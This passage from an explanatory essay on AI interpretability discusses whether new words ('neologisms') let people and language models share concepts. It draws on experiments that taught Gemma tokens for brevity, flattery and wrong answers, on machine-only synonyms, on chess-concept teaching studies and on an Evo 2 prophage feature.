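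One objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible but consider it impractical, just as it would be impractical to define a house every time we mentioned one. This is an argument for neologisms as a convenience, but it is weaker support for the claim in the paper's title, since a long description could still produce understanding.

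Later experiments tested new words on language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. They at first gave the new token the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate", and left the rest of the model unchanged.

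They then added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap, to 700 questions. Each question had sample answers showing the chosen concept, for example answers one sentence long, and the model's usual answers for comparison. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make the sample answers more probable, both outright and relative to the usual ones. The researchers measured success on 100 other questions:

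share of gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (score of sample answers − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the sample answers averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap.

### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers next asked Gemma to describe its new words, which it had learned without definitions. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

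Gemma could have invented a fluent definition, so the researchers replaced the new word with the description and checked whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. For the longer descriptions, a second model first condensed Gemma's replies to twelve questions into one instruction. The table shows the share of the gap that each version closed for five of the seven concepts.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
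|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked well, but a description can score high without capturing the word's meaning. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, which means it had a stronger effect than the sample answers themselves. It also included instructions to use random characters, incomplete sentences and spelling mistakes, which can produce wrong answers but are not what "wrong" means.

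Some synonyms, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", changed a model's output but did not make sense to people. In an informal trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model. Such a synonym can pass the replacement test without informing a human reader, because the test measures only a description's effect on a model.

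People also chose the concepts in these experiments, such as flattery and brevity, and could already describe them. The experiments therefore mainly show that a person can give a model a word for a human concept. Teaching a person a machine's concept, as Schut and colleagues tried to do, is the harder part of the proposal.

### Whether teachability makes opacity temporary

When people learn to recognise a factor they previously could not, even if only some of the time, this shows that the factor was not inherently opaque to them. Other opaque factors may be teachable too, but one success is much weaker evidence that every factor can be taught.

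Researchers chose the factors in these studies because the factors seemed teachable. Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of their candidate factors after testing them on a network, and then recruited players near the limit of human chess knowledge. Oruç's team could teach only features that its members had spotted in the visualisations. We therefore can't estimate from either study what share of a network's factors people could learn. The 97.6% doesn't measure the share that people couldn't learn, because the test used networks rather than people, and a candidate could fail it by applying to only one position.

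Limits on memory and perception are another obstacle. Suppose a variable is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and no shorter rule approximates it. A person can understand every multiplication but cannot remember all the weights or judge the total by eye. Practice might help if the total correlated with something visible. Otherwise, the person could rely on a computer, as a colour-blind observer relies on an instrument. But if the model under examination is the only instrument that detects the factor, the person has no independent way to check it.

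Naming a factor may hide this problem, because people can use a word successfully without understanding what it refers to. Hewitt and colleagues accept this distinction in their position paper. Their later experiments include a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. Anyone can type the word and get this effect, but few people could tell to which of two answers Gemini would assign the higher probability.

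A feature's name can also be accurate in some cases but not others. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (2026) reports that the feature identifies prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it is noisy or active outside them. As a prophage detector, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. A biologist who learned to interpret the feature from genomes where it works well would misinterpret it in the others.

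### What a failed attempt would show

When learners do not improve, the factor may be beyond them, but the lesson may also have been too short, the examples poor or the test too small. The chess study tested each player on only four puzzles per concept before teaching and four after. If teaching doubled a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%, the player's score would still be no higher afterward about 34% of the time. Among 13 concepts, that would happen with four or five on average, even if the players had learned all of them equally well. Schut and colleagues found no improvement on five, so their results do not show that any particular concept was unteachable.

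When people fail to learn a concept, the failure is more informative if a student network has learned it from the same examples, because the examples must then contain enough information for at least one learner. It is also more informative if the same people have learned other concepts by the same method, because the method is then less likely to be bad in general. The remaining explanation would be that these people struggle to learn this particular concept with this method and amount of practice. Longer training or a different way of explaining the concept might still work, unless there is a reason, such as a known limit of human memory, to expect further attempts to fail.
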